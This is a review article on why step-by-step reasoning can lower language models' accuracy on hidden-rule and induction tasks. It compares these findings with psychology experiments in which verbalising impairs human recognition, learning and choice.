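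To test the first reason, they replaced the reasoning with irrelevant text by having models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this text grew from about 150 to 1,200 tokens, so distance seems to matter, though reciting a poem also gives the model a second task, which may explain some of the drop. But on MiniARC and on COGS, a language benchmark, models did better after the irrelevant text than after their own reasoning, even when the irrelevant text was longer.

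In another test, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini remove any final answer from a model's reasoning trace, then moved the trace before the examples and asked for a direct answer. Accuracy rose substantially but stayed below that of ordinary direct answering, so the content of the traces must have caused some of the harm, along with their position.

The palindrome results in *SyntaxBench*, where thinking hurt performance only when the prompt contained solved examples, also fit the distance explanation. The scoring program could read every answer, so unreadable answers can't explain the drop. However, the model presumably already knew what a palindrome is, so it didn't have to learn a hidden rule from the examples.

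Zheng and colleagues tested the second reason by asking six models to state the rule from the examples and, separately, to apply the correct rule when the prompt supplied it. The models were consistently worse at stating rules than at applying them. On MiniSCAN, a task that involves translating one set of invented words into another, they got both parts right on only 5.32 per cent of questions, yet they answered 16.65 per cent correctly with chain of thought.

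Some right answers evidently came with a wrong rule. In one case, the hidden rule was to keep everything after the first zero, and the input was [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93]. Llama-3.1-405B described a rule involving numbers larger than the ones after them, and wrote a short program that would have returned [89, 21, 53, 40]. Its final answer was [53, 40, 93], which is correct. This trace was not faithful, since the answer contradicts the program just before it.

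Zheng and colleagues conclude that the answer after a trace comes from two processes, the stated reasoning and an implicit one like direct answering, and that the implicit one produces most of the correct answers. Among list-task questions that chain of thought got right, the stated rule was wrong and direct answering right 7.5 times as often as the rule was right and direct answering wrong. On MiniSCAN, the ratio was 3.6. These ratios are weaker evidence than the Llama example, because if models are better at answering directly than at stating rules, the first kind of case will be more common whatever produced the answer.

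### Reasoning models on three of the benchmarks

The main experiment left out reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, because they couldn't answer directly. The gap of 5.10 points therefore applies only to prompted chain of thought in ordinary models. Zheng and colleagues separately compared three reasoning models with ordinary models on MiniARC, COGS and RAVEN, which consists of rows of symbols with one missing. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

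| Model | Output | MiniARC | COGS | RAVEN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Direct answer | 24.8 | 36.0 | 24.3 | 28.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct answer | 27.5 | 30.8 | 21.1 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Direct answer | 23.5 | 20.4 | 23.7 | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Long trace | 28.9 | 24.0 | 27.6 | 26.8 |
| o1-mini | Long trace | 30.2 | 10.6 | 15.3 | 18.7 |
| QwQ-32B | Long trace | 18.7 | 13.0 | 8.8 | 13.5 |

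Zheng and colleagues emphasise that the reasoning models did no better overall, although they generated about 40 times as many tokens. But two of those models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, are fairly small. The fairest comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model. R1 did better on symbols, worse on language and about the same on grids, where it answered two more of the 149 questions correctly.

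DeepSeek-V3 scored 15.4 per cent on MiniARC when prompted to reason step by step. R1, which was trained to reason, scored 28.9 per cent. This suggests that reasoning training can recover most of the accuracy lost through prompted reasoning on such puzzles, even though it lengthens the traces and so puts the examples further from the answer. Reasoning models have since scored over 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, so explicit reasoning's difficulty with inferring grid rules did not last.

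### Hidden rules in chess, poker, dice and blackjack

Scoring only a model's output doesn't show whether the model found the rule. In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (first released as *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*), Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models read records of games played under undisclosed rules and then state those rules. In the chess version, each of eight types of piece followed its own rule and appeared at least three times in the record. Four of the rules were ordinary, such as moving any number of squares diagonally, and four were special, such as moving any number of squares in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically. The poker, dice and blackjack versions also mixed ordinary rules with invented ones, such as a dice rule that a prime total beats every other roll.

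Most models identified over 90 per cent of the ordinary rules. This is weak evidence that they learned from the examples, because a model trained on text about poker can output the rule that a flush beats a straight without using the example hands. On the special chess rule with the two-square shift, ordinary models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with less than 25 per cent for their reasoning counterparts. Jin and colleagues report similar gaps in the other games.

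The two groups consist of different models, so the gap can't be put down to reasoning alone:

| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | o3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1, 32-billion-parameter version |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Max | QwQ-32B |
| xAI | Grok-2 | Grok-3-mini |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the version of R1 in this test. Size is a less likely explanation for o3, which was among OpenAI's most capable models at the time.

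GPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested, judged three times whether each stated rule matched the hidden one, and the majority verdict counted. Jin and colleagues had three people judge 100 of the rules without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts, and their majority agreed with GPT-4o on all 100. But o3 wrote all of those rules, so this check can't rule out that GPT-4o was more lenient towards rules in its own wording. The same few moves can also fit several rules, and GPT-4o accepted only the intended one.

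Every model in this experiment had to state the rule in words, and the prompt told it not to express uncertainty. The experiment therefore measures the effect of long deliberation before stating a rule. It can't show whether stating a rule loses information that a model would use if it only had to predict the next legal move.

In the failed traces, the reasoning models' most common error was doing arithmetic where none was needed, which made up 40 to 61 per cent of failures depending on the game and model. For example, when a chess piece moved from b1 to i3, seven squares across and two up, one model calculated a straight-line distance of 7.28 and concluded that the piece could move to any square within a distance of about 8.

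Jin and colleagues then gave the reasoning models a template for breaking down the task, a worked example without arithmetic and a limit of 1,000 tokens. Together, these raised accuracy on several special rules by 20 to 40 per cent, and in most games the reasoning models overtook the ordinary ones. But the improvement is poor evidence that better-organised reasoning solves the problem, because the instructions revealed some of the answers. The template suggested looking for "a prime number sequence" and the worked example mentioned alternating colours, and both are hidden rules in the poker game.

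### Whether error falls and then rises

Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of why long reasoning does harm. They treat reasoning as a series of questions that the model asks itself, each of which moves its belief towards or away from the truth. If eₖ is the error in the belief after step k, then

eₖ = (1 − γα)eₖ₋₁ − γεₖ

Here α measures how well the question targets the remaining error. It is 1 for a perfect question, 0 for a useless one and negative for a misleading one. The step size γ is how far the model moves its belief in response to the answer, and εₖ is random noise with variance σ². If α, γ and σ² stay the same throughout, the expected squared error E follows

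Eₖ = (1 − γα)² Eₖ₋₁ + γ²σ²

Jin and colleagues state a theorem that this error always follows a U-shaped curve, falling until the number of steps reaches an optimum and then rising. The recursion doesn't produce this pattern. The table shows values calculated from the recursion with γ = 0.5 and σ² = 1.

| Quality of the questions | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
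| Always α = 0.5 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 1.66 | 1.18 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Always α = 0.5, with a better start | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| At random, α = 1 or α = 0 | 4.00 | 2.75 | 1.97 | 1.48 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| α = 0.5 for three steps, then −0.5 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 1.66 | 1.18 | 2.10 | 3.53 | None |

With constant values, the error moves towards a limit without changing direction, falling if it starts above the limit and rising if it starts below. The proof assumes that noise from the steps grows without bound, although each new step also shrinks the noise left by earlier ones. For the first row, Jin and colleagues' formula gives step 4 as the best step to stop at, but the error is lower at step 5 and keeps falling after that.

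The paper's general theorem includes an extra term for variation in the quality of the questions, and assumes that this term never shrinks. If the term grows enough, the curve turns upwards, but this result then comes from the assumption. Random variation in the questions doesn't justify the assumption. In the third row, where half the questions are perfect and half are useless, the extra error compared with the first row peaks at step 2 and then shrinks, so the curve still doesn't turn upwards.

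A U-shape appears in the last row, where the questions become misleading partway through. The same may happen in some real traces, including those in which Gema and colleagues saw models return to distractors after finding the simple answer. But the recursion can't explain why the questions become misleading, because nothing in it causes that change.

*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) derives a turning point from the way a model was trained. The model must infer the hidden weights that connect example inputs to their outputs. In training, it learns to improve an estimate of the weights in one step. At test time, it writes down its estimate and applies the same step repeatedly.

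Each application multiplies the error in the estimate by the same matrix, so parts of the error can shrink or grow at different rates. In a simplified example, one part starts at 2 and halves at every step, while another starts at 0.1 and grows by 30 per cent per step. The sum of their squares falls from 4.01 to 1.02, 0.28, 0.11 and 0.10, then rises to 0.14 and 0.23. The early steps help because the large part is shrinking, but eventually the growing part dominates.

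In the theory, error grows like this when the model has trained on too few different tasks and has learned a slightly wrong update. With two prompt examples per hidden weight and no noise in the training data, the turning point disappears once training covers more than 3.5 tasks per weight. Just below that threshold, it comes very late, after a number of steps inversely proportional to the shortfall in tasks. More varied training and longer reasoning can't make up for too few examples in the prompt. With half as many examples as hidden weights, about half of the original squared error remains, because the examples don't contain enough information to determine the weights.

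Overthinking occurs here even though the training and test tasks come from the same distribution. Takanami and Pehlevan found the same general pattern in small trained models that use the same type of attention as ordinary transformers. However, the steps in this theory are numerical estimates, so the theory doesn't cover losses from putting a rule into words.

### Models that choose their own tests

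When the examples are fixed, a model with a wrong rule can't look for evidence against it. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) lets models gather more examples, in a game adapted from an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and let them propose other sets of three numbers. People tended to assume that the rule was even numbers rising by two and to try sets such as 8, 10, 12. The actual rule was any rising sequence, so these sets always fitted and couldn't expose the mistake, whereas 1, 2, 3 would have.

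In FalsifyBench, the hidden rule is a category such as "animal", and the three starting items come from a narrower one, such as vertebrates. The model can propose three new items per turn and learns whether all of them fit. It has 20 turns to name the category.

When a model can run tests, writing down its current guess at the rule can help in a way that it can't in Zheng and colleagues' puzzles. The model can deliberately test items that don't fit the guess, and the feedback can correct a wrong guess before it becomes the final answer.

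Here the top scores came from reasoning models. GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75 of 100 games and GPT-OSS-120B in 68. Among instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions without writing a long trace, DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, with 41. But two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, found only 12 and 21 rules, fewer than any instruction-tuned model.

Success was closely linked to the choice of tests. The instruction-tuned models predicted that 66 to 82 per cent of their tests would confirm their guess, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.2-Chat. GPT-5.2-Chat used such tests more often in the games it lost (50 per cent) than in those it won (20 per cent). This doesn't prove that better tests caused the wins, because some categories were harder. When the hidden rule was "artifact", most models won at most 30 per cent of games and also used confirming tests most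 often.

FalsifyBench also compares reasoning models with separate instruction-tuned models, so its comparison has the same weakness as Jin and colleagues'. In *Failing to Falsify*, turning on thinking in the same model raised success but did not improve the tests. The better tests in FalsifyBench may therefore come from the models' training or general ability more than from the reasoning traces they wrote during the game.

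FalsifyBench also has no condition in which models give only a direct answer. Every model had to write its guess and a reason with each test. The required format put the items first, so an instruction-tuned model that followed it chose its items before explaining them. In later turns, however, the model could read its earlier guesses and the feedback on them.

When the reasoning models failed, they had often made guesses about the words themselves, such as that all the items began with the same letter. GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one such guess in 92 per cent of the games it lost, partly because longer games allowed more guesses. A losing game could last for 20 turns, while its wins took fewer than six on average. Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that the stronger models sometimes reached the right category, then abandoned it or ran out of turns without submitting it.

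## How verbal deliberation helps and harms people

People who put their thoughts into words while they learn, choose or remember sometimes do better than people who don't, and sometimes worse. This depends partly on the task and partly on what the experimenter asks them to say. People who think aloud voice thoughts they would have had anyway, whereas having to describe a face or explain why an object belongs to a category makes people produce thoughts they might not otherwise have had.

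### Thinking aloud and explaining

In a 2011 meta-analysis, Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud took extra time but barely changed accuracy, with an average correlation of −0.03 between thinking aloud and performance. Asking people to describe or explain their thoughts improved their performance on average.

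Effects can differ between tasks or groups even when their average is near zero. Chin and Schooler (2008), in *Why do words hurt?*, cite an experiment by Kim in which talking aloud made East Asian Americans, but not European Americans, worse at reasoning problems. Still, the meta-analysis makes thinking aloud a useful control condition. If people who explain perform differently from people who think aloud, speaking by itself can't be the reason.

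### Explanations and the search for a rule

Students who explain material to themselves as they study generally learn more. *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (Williams and Lombrozo, 2010) reports that researchers have found this with physics problems, biology texts and children's understanding of number. Students who explained learned more than those who thought aloud, read the text twice, or got feedback without explaining. The benefit was greatest on problems that went beyond the material studied.

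Williams and Lombrozo suggest that this happens because explaining something means showing how it fits a general pattern, so people who try to explain look for patterns. They tested this with eight drawings of robots, four "glorps" and four "drents". Body shape, square or round, gave the right category for six of the eight. A less obvious rule, that glorps had pointed feet and drents had flat ones, worked for all eight, though no two robots had the same feet.

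The 150 participants saw each robot for 50 seconds with its category name. Half typed an explanation of why the robot might belong to that category, and half typed a description of it. Of the 75 who explained, 26 found the foot rule, compared with 6 of the 75 who described. Most of the describers who reported a rule relied on body shape. Yet the describers had mentioned feet more often than the explainers, so attention to the feet was not enough to find the rule. The explainers were also better at classifying robots with foot shapes they had never seen.

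Describers, however, were better at telling most of the original robots from similar new ones. This difference was clearest among people who had reported neither rule, so it did not come from explainers who found the foot rule and then ignored the details.

Having to describe the robots might have held people back, so a second experiment, with 240 participants, compared explaining with thinking aloud. Everyone knew they would have to classify robots later. Explaining tripled the number of people who found the foot rule, from 16 of the 120 who thought aloud to 48 of the 120 who explained, but most explainers still missed it.

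The same search for a pattern does harm when the pattern has exceptions. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder had 240 people learn which of ten imaginary vehicles were "Daxes" and which were "Kezes". Each vehicle had its own colour, so people could memorise the colours. Another feature, such as "drives on glaciers" or "used on safaris", suggested a cold or a warm climate. For some participants, climate always predicted the category. For others, two of the ten vehicles broke the pattern in every round.

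When the categories had exceptions, people who explained took longer to learn them than people who thought aloud (d = 0.38, where d is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations). Of the explainers, 52 per cent never classified all ten vehicles correctly within 15 rounds, compared with 25 per cent of those who thought aloud. When there were no exceptions, the explainers learned slightly faster, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In a test afterwards, the explainers knew the climate features better (d = 0.40) and the colours worse (d = 0.31).

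A second experiment, with 164 participants, used ten invented people who gave to charity either rarely or often. Age and personality predicted who gave often, either perfectly or with some exceptions, and each person could always be identified by name and picture. One group explained each person's behaviour while studying it, and the other expected to explain it later. Explaining increased errors when there were exceptions (d = 0.54) and made almost no difference when there were none (d = 0.08). The explainers still made more errors on the exceptions in the fifth round, after seeing the right answer every time.

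Williams and colleagues designed these categories so that memorising would always work and the pattern would sometimes fail. In other settings the opposite is often true, and they acknowledge that ignoring exceptions can help when observations are noisy. They also describe a similar trade-off in earlier experiments by Needham and Begg (1991). People who explained the solutions to riddle-like problems solved analogous problems better than people who memorised the solutions, but remembered the original examples less well.

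Explaining can also make a contradiction harder to see. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2012 study by Khemlani and Johnson-Laird in which people first explained how inconsistent statements could all be true. Suppose everyone who is kind is popular, and Anna is kind but not popular. A person who explains this by suggesting that Anna's neighbours are jealous makes the story plausible, and may then no longer notice that the two statements contradict each other.

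### Second thoughts and stated reasons

Deliberation can help when a question has a tempting wrong answer, as the bat-and-ball problem does. Liu and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Travers and colleagues for the finding that people who deliberate longer are more likely to answer such questions correctly. Travers and colleagues tracked people's mouse movements as they chose between answers on a screen. People who chose the right answer had first moved the mouse towards the tempting one, while those who chose the tempting answer showed no sign of being drawn to the right one.

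These paths are good evidence that the people who succeeded had overcome a wrong first impulse. They are weaker evidence that more time would help everyone, because participants chose how long to think, and those who thought longer may also have been better at such problems.

Giving reasons for a personal preference can change the preference. In *Thinking too much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler asked 49 students to taste and rate strawberry jams. The ratings of students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam had an average correlation of 0.11 with experts' ratings, compared with 0.55 for students who simply rated the jams.

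In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every course on every attribute. Both groups agreed less with expert opinion than a control group did, apparently because analysing reasons can draw attention to unhelpful criteria, while rating every attribute can make the options seem more alike.

Agreement with experts is a questionable measure of whether someone has chosen well, particularly for jam, because a student who disagrees with a panel of tasters may have different tastes. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a preference that changes after reflection might even be better informed. They used a more convincing measure, people's satisfaction with an item they had chosen to keep. Students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less happy with it a few weeks later than students who chose without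 analysing their reasons.

Analysing reasons might do harm because people often don't know what caused their judgement. Nisbett and Wilson argued this in a 1977 paper. In one of their examples, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the stockings, and nearly all of them denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer a plausible cause, much as an outside observer would, instead of observing the real one.

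Nisbett and Wilson's general claim was too strong. According to *Introspection illusion*, an encyclopedia article, they held that people have access to mental contents, such as feelings, but not to the processes behind them. Critics objected that the idea of a "process" was unclear and that unambiguous tests are hard to design, and in 2002 Wilson conceded that the 1977 claims had gone too far. Some of the evidence was also thin. A reader's comment on *The Limits of Introspection*, a forum post, notes that the 1977 paper relied on unpublished data and gave no statistics for an example involving electric shocks. The stockings study shows that people can be confidently wrong about a cause, but not that they usually are.

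A bolder claim about choices has not survived. In 2004, the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis reported that people chose better between four apartments, each with 12 attributes, after a few minutes of distraction than after thinking about the choice for the same time. He attributed this to unconscious thought, which he believed could weigh many attributes at once. In 2015, Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with 399 people, under the conditions that supporters considered most favourable, and found no advantage for distraction. Their meta-analysis showed that the earlier positive results came from small studies. So there is no reliable evidence that distraction beats deliberation, even for complicated choices. (The failure to find a difference doesn't show that deliberation is better, either.)

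### Describing a face

Verbal overshadowing is the finding that describing something in words can impair later recognition of it. In experiments that Schooler and Engstler-Schooler reported in 1990, participants watched a video of a staged bank robbery. Some then spent five minutes describing the robber's face, while others listed American states and their capitals. Later, everyone tried to pick the robber out of eight photographs. In one of the experiments, 64 per cent of the control group identified him, but only 39 per cent of those who had described him did.

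Later studies mostly found smaller effects, and some found none. The published studies also reported more statistically significant results than their small samples should have produced, which suggests that studies that found no significant effect often went unpublished. To settle the size of the effect, Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, ran the experiment in many laboratories with the original video and photographs. Every laboratory registered its plan before collecting data.

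In the experiment that the laboratories meant to copy, participants did an unrelated task for 20 minutes, then wrote their descriptions and saw the photographs immediately afterwards. The plan mistakenly had participants write their descriptions straight after the video and then do a crossword for 20 minutes. One laboratory noticed the error before anyone had analysed the results. The organisers then added a second round in the intended order, which made the project a large test of timing as well.

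When participants gave the description straight after the video, 31 laboratories found an average loss of 4.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). When they gave it just before the photographs, 22 laboratories found an average loss of 16.3 points (12.1 to 20.5), and all 22 found a loss. So verbal overshadowing replicated, but its size depended greatly on the timing. Alogna and colleagues point out that no single laboratory in the first round found a difference that clearly excluded zero. A simple count of successes and failures would therefore have missed the effect.

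A weakness of all these experiments is that the robber was always among the photographs. People who had described him might have been worse at recognising him, or just more reluctant to pick anyone. The errors in the replication suggest that describers were somewhat more cautious. When they were wrong, they were more likely than the control group to say that the robber was absent, and less likely to pick an innocent person.

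Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, separated caution from memory by showing some participants photographs that did not include the robber. This let them measure discriminability, which is how well people tell guilty from innocent faces, regardless of how willing they are to choose. The next table compares the percentages of people who correctly identified the robber in a set of photographs.

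| When participants described him | Experiment | Control group | Described him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the photographs | Original, 1990 | 64 | 39 |
| Just before the photographs | 22 laboratories, 2014 | 54 | 38 |
| Just before the photographs | With innocent sets added | 62 | 38 |
| Straight after the video | Original, 1990 | 71 | 49 |
| Straight after the video | 31 laboratories, 2014 | 55 | 51 |
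| Straight after the video | With innocent sets added | 49 | 52 |

Participants who described the robber straight after the video were no worse than the control group at telling him apart from innocent people, but those who described him after 20 minutes were clearly worse. The same happened when participants saw a single photograph and had to say whether it showed the robber. In that test, people who described him straight away were more cautious than the control group. They identified him less often (57 per cent against 65), but they also wrongly accused innocent people less often (18 per cent against 29).

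The loss of discriminability after a delay therefore seems to be a real impairment, but it is little help in judging how far to trust a particular witness. When people were highly confident, their identifications from the set of photographs were right 91 per cent of the time after a delayed description and 95 per cent of the time without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Wilson and colleagues note that a witness's confidence is far more informative than whether the witness has described the suspect.

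It is also unclear which delay matters, because swapping the order of the tasks changes both the time between the video and the description and the time between the description and the photographs. If the harm depends on choosing a photograph immediately after describing the face, it should rarely matter in police work, where days may pass between the two. If it depends on describing a face some time after seeing it, it could affect most witnesses.

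### Skills and solutions that are hard to describe

People can also learn patterns that they can't put into words. In an artificial grammar experiment, a diagram determines which letters may follow one another. It might allow only P or X after an initial T. Participants study strings that follow the diagram, often without knowing that there are rules. They then do better than chance at telling which new strings fit the diagram, but they usually can't explain how.

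In 1976, Arthur Reber reported that people told to look for the rules behind a set of strings did worse than people who just memorised the strings. In an experiment by Fallshore and Schooler (1993), everyone memorised strings first, and half then put the rules they had learned into words. That half did significantly worse at applying what they had learned to new material. Searching for rules may therefore interfere with learning, while stating them afterwards may interfere with using what was already learned. Liu and colleagues note that some studies of rule-seeking instructions found harm and others did not, so Reber's result is less secure than the one for faces.

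Insight problems are puzzles that people tend to solve suddenly, after dropping a wrong assumption. In a standard example, a dark drawer holds black and brown socks in the ratio five to four, and you must work out how many to take to be sure of a matching pair. The answer is three, whatever the ratio. In *Thoughts Beyond Words* (1993), Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks interrupted people who were working on insight problems. Those who had to describe their strategies during the break solved significantly fewer problems than those who did something unrelated. A second experiment had the same result and ruled out the possibility that the control group had merely benefited from a rest.

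Chin and Schooler report that speaking while solving also impaired performance on insight problems, but not on analytic problems, which people can work through in steps. Later results are mixed. In some experiments, thinking aloud did not impair insight, or slowed people down without reducing the number of problems they eventually solved. The large meta-analysis of thinking aloud also makes a general impairment unlikely. The result for people who had to describe their strategies is easier to reconcile with the meta-analysis, since they did more than voice their current thoughts.

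Verbalising can hurt performance even on purely verbal material if the useful part is hard to express. Chin and Schooler describe an experiment by Sieck, Quinn and Schooler in which people judged how well two stories matched. Some pairs shared only names or places, and others shared an underlying structure. People who listed reasons for their judgements were worse at telling the two kinds of match apart. In *Skimming the surface* (2004), Lane and Schooler found a similar effect on memory. People who verbalised were more likely to recall stories that resembled each other only on the surface.

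Some physical knowledge is easier to use by imagining a movement. For example, if a wide and a narrow glass have the same height and are filled to the same level, the wide one spills at a smaller tilt. Liu and colleagues cite work by Schwartz and Black (1999) showing that people can misjudge this when they reason in words but do better when they imagine tilting the glass. Imagining the movement gives people access to knowledge that reasoning in words doesn't, so verbal reasoning may not itself do any damage here.

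### Why words can do harm

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler originally attributed the impairment to a poor match between words and what they describe. A face has a particular overall look, but a description mostly lists features such as brown hair and a thin nose. If people later rely on the description as well as the image, they will find that the description fits several of the photographs. This explanation doesn't require the image to be lost. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino cite an experiment from the 1990 paper in which giving people little time to choose reduced the impairment. The visual memory was apparently still there and came to mind before the verbal one.

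The strongest support for a mismatch comes from people who are better at perceiving something than at describing it. According to Chin and Schooler, describing a wine impaired later recognition only in regular drinkers without formal training. Experts had the words for what they tasted, and people who didn't drink wine had tasted little that a description could distort. Because the wine drinkers had chosen their own level of training, other differences between them could have contributed to the result. In a later study, researchers therefore trained participants on mushrooms. Describing a mushroom impaired recognition after training in telling mushrooms apart by eye, but tended to improve it after training in concepts for describing them.

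A mismatch could also explain why delay matters. Wilson and colleagues found that descriptions written straight after the robbery contained more details that set the robber apart from the other faces (d = 0.22). They then gave one description each to 128 people who had not seen the video and asked them to pick him out. Of those who read an early description, 14 per cent chose correctly, compared with 3 per cent of those who read a late one. The groups had only 63 and 65 people, so these figures represent about nine correct choices and two. Random guessing among eight faces would be right 12.5 per cent of the time, so the early descriptions were of little use to readers, and the late ones may have pointed towards the wrong faces.

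Other results are hard to explain by the content of people's descriptions. In several studies that Chin and Schooler review, how well people described something did not predict how well they recognized it. Describing one face also impaired recognition of a different face, and describing a car impaired recognition of both the car and a face. People had not described the face they were tested on, so an inaccurate description of it could not have interfered.

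This led Schooler and others to propose that verbalising changes how people process what they see next. People normally recognise a face as a whole. Describing it makes them attend to separate features, and they may still be attending to features when they see the photographs. Macrae and Lewis produced a similar effect without any description. They showed people large letters made up of small ones, such as an S made of Js. People who reported the small letters were then worse than a control group at identifying the robber from the 1990 video, and those who reported the large letters were better.

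A shift in processing should wear off, and some evidence suggests it does. Chin and Schooler report that the impairment shrank when researchers put a delay, some music or a maze between the description and the test. The much smaller loss in the 31 laboratories, where 20 minutes passed before the photographs, fits this explanation too, but it also fits the idea that early descriptions are more accurate. The main gap is that, as of 2008, hardly anyone had measured the supposed shift directly, for example by checking whether people who had just described a face were more likely to notice the small letters. The explanation also does not easily account for experiments in which naming a picture on first seeing it makes it harder to rotate mentally later, because words were part of the processing from the start.

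Clare and Lewandowsky suggested in 2004 that describing a face only makes people more cautious about identifying someone. That would explain some of the missed identifications, and the single-photograph test shows an effect of caution alone. But caution can't explain the lower discriminability after a delay, or the impairment found in experiments where participants had to choose somebody.

None of this explains the trouble with exceptions, because the vehicles were presented as lists of words, with no image to distort, and the control group was talking too. A preference for simple, broad rules explains the results much better. People who explained learned more about the climate pattern but less about the colours, whereas better attention or more effort should have improved both. The preference would help whenever the broad rule is right, as it was with the robots' feet.

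Limited working memory, the limit on how much a person can keep in mind at once, is the weakest of the proposed explanations. Researchers proposed it to explain why deliberation fails when a choice involves dozens of attributes, but the replication of the apartment experiment found little evidence of that failure. Limited working memory may still matter in some long deliberations, but it can't be the main reason that describing a face made participants worse at remembering it, since they had only one face to remember and five minutes to describe it.

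Chin and Schooler expect different mechanisms to be responsible in different situations. *When do words hurt?*, a later paper on visual memory, reports that the demands of the final test can weaken or even reverse the effect of verbalising. If the photographs differed mainly in something easy to name, such as a scar, a witness who had written "scar on the left cheek" would presumably have an advantage.

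## Testing language models on the tasks where deliberation harms people

Liu and colleagues looked for tasks on which chain of thought makes language models perform worse. They chose six tasks on which psychologists had reported that verbal thinking harms people's performance, built much larger versions of them, and compared the models' direct answers with their answers after step-by-step reasoning. They tested models from 2024 and published the results in 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

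Reasoning clearly harmed performance on the three tasks that involved artificial grammars, faces, and vehicles with exceptions. On the other three, it helped some models, harmed others, or made no measurable difference.

### Artificial grammars

For this task, Liu and colleagues generated 100 random grammars, each a diagram of which letters can follow one another. For each grammar, the model saw 15 strings that followed the diagram and then judged whether 44 new strings also followed it, each in a separate question. Half of the new strings did, and the other half had one wrong letter. The table shows the percentage of the 4,400 judgements that were right. Guessing would get 50% right on average.

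| Model | Direct answer | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 51.5 |

Seven of the eight models did worse with steps, but only GPT-4o lost more than 10 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not get worse.

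In one failed trace, GPT-4o wrote that all the example strings had seven letters and rejected DGBDQC because it has six. But nine of the 15 examples had five or six letters, and DGBDQC follows the grammar. Each of its pairs of neighbouring letters (DG, GB, BD, DQ and QC) occurs in the examples, so a model that merely responded to familiar pairs would have accepted it. A model can lose this kind of information when it puts a rule into words.

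Telling GPT-4o to look for such pairs in its reasoning helped only a little. On 440 questions from ten of the grammars, it scored 94.0 per cent when answering directly, 62.5 per cent with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 68.4 per cent with the hint. Having it write five lines of thought and vote on the best gave 64.5 per cent. Reasoning also lowered accuracy on simpler grammars, until they became trivial. With four points in the diagram instead of six, accuracy was 83.7 per cent without reasoning and 66.5 per cent with it. With three points, it was perfect either way.

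The best-known figure from the paper is a drop of 36.3 points for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Nobody could switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so Liu and colleagues compared its score of 57.7 per cent with the 94.0 per cent that GPT-4o scored on the same 440 questions without step-by-step reasoning. Because the two models differ in other ways, the figure doesn't measure the effect of reasoning. GPT-4o's own score fell by 31.5 points when it reasoned step by step, which is better evidence of that effect and makes it likely that reasoning also hurt o1-preview.

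It is less clear why the reasoning steps lowered accuracy. Stating a bad rule may have hurt, but so may the added text between the examples and the answer, which Zheng and colleagues found can lower accuracy by itself. The grammar experiments didn't separate the two effects. Reasoning can still work on letter strings when the prompt states the task, as in *SyntaxBench*, where a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 found the longest string in 99.8 per cent of cases.

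### Matching faces

In the face task, the model saw a picture of a person and had to find the same person among five other pictures. Liu and colleagues made 500 such problems with an image generator. All the faces in a problem fitted the same description of race, gender, age group, eye colour and hair, so the model could not use that description to find the right one. Random guessing would score 20 per cent.

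| Model | Direct answer | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 51.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0 | 29.6 |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| InternVL2 26B | 9.2 | 6.0 |

All six models scored lower when they reasoned step by step, although the larger InternVL2 model's 2-point loss could easily be due to chance. The weaker models fell below the guessing rate because they often answered that every picture showed the same person, so their scores are poor evidence of how well they recognise faces.

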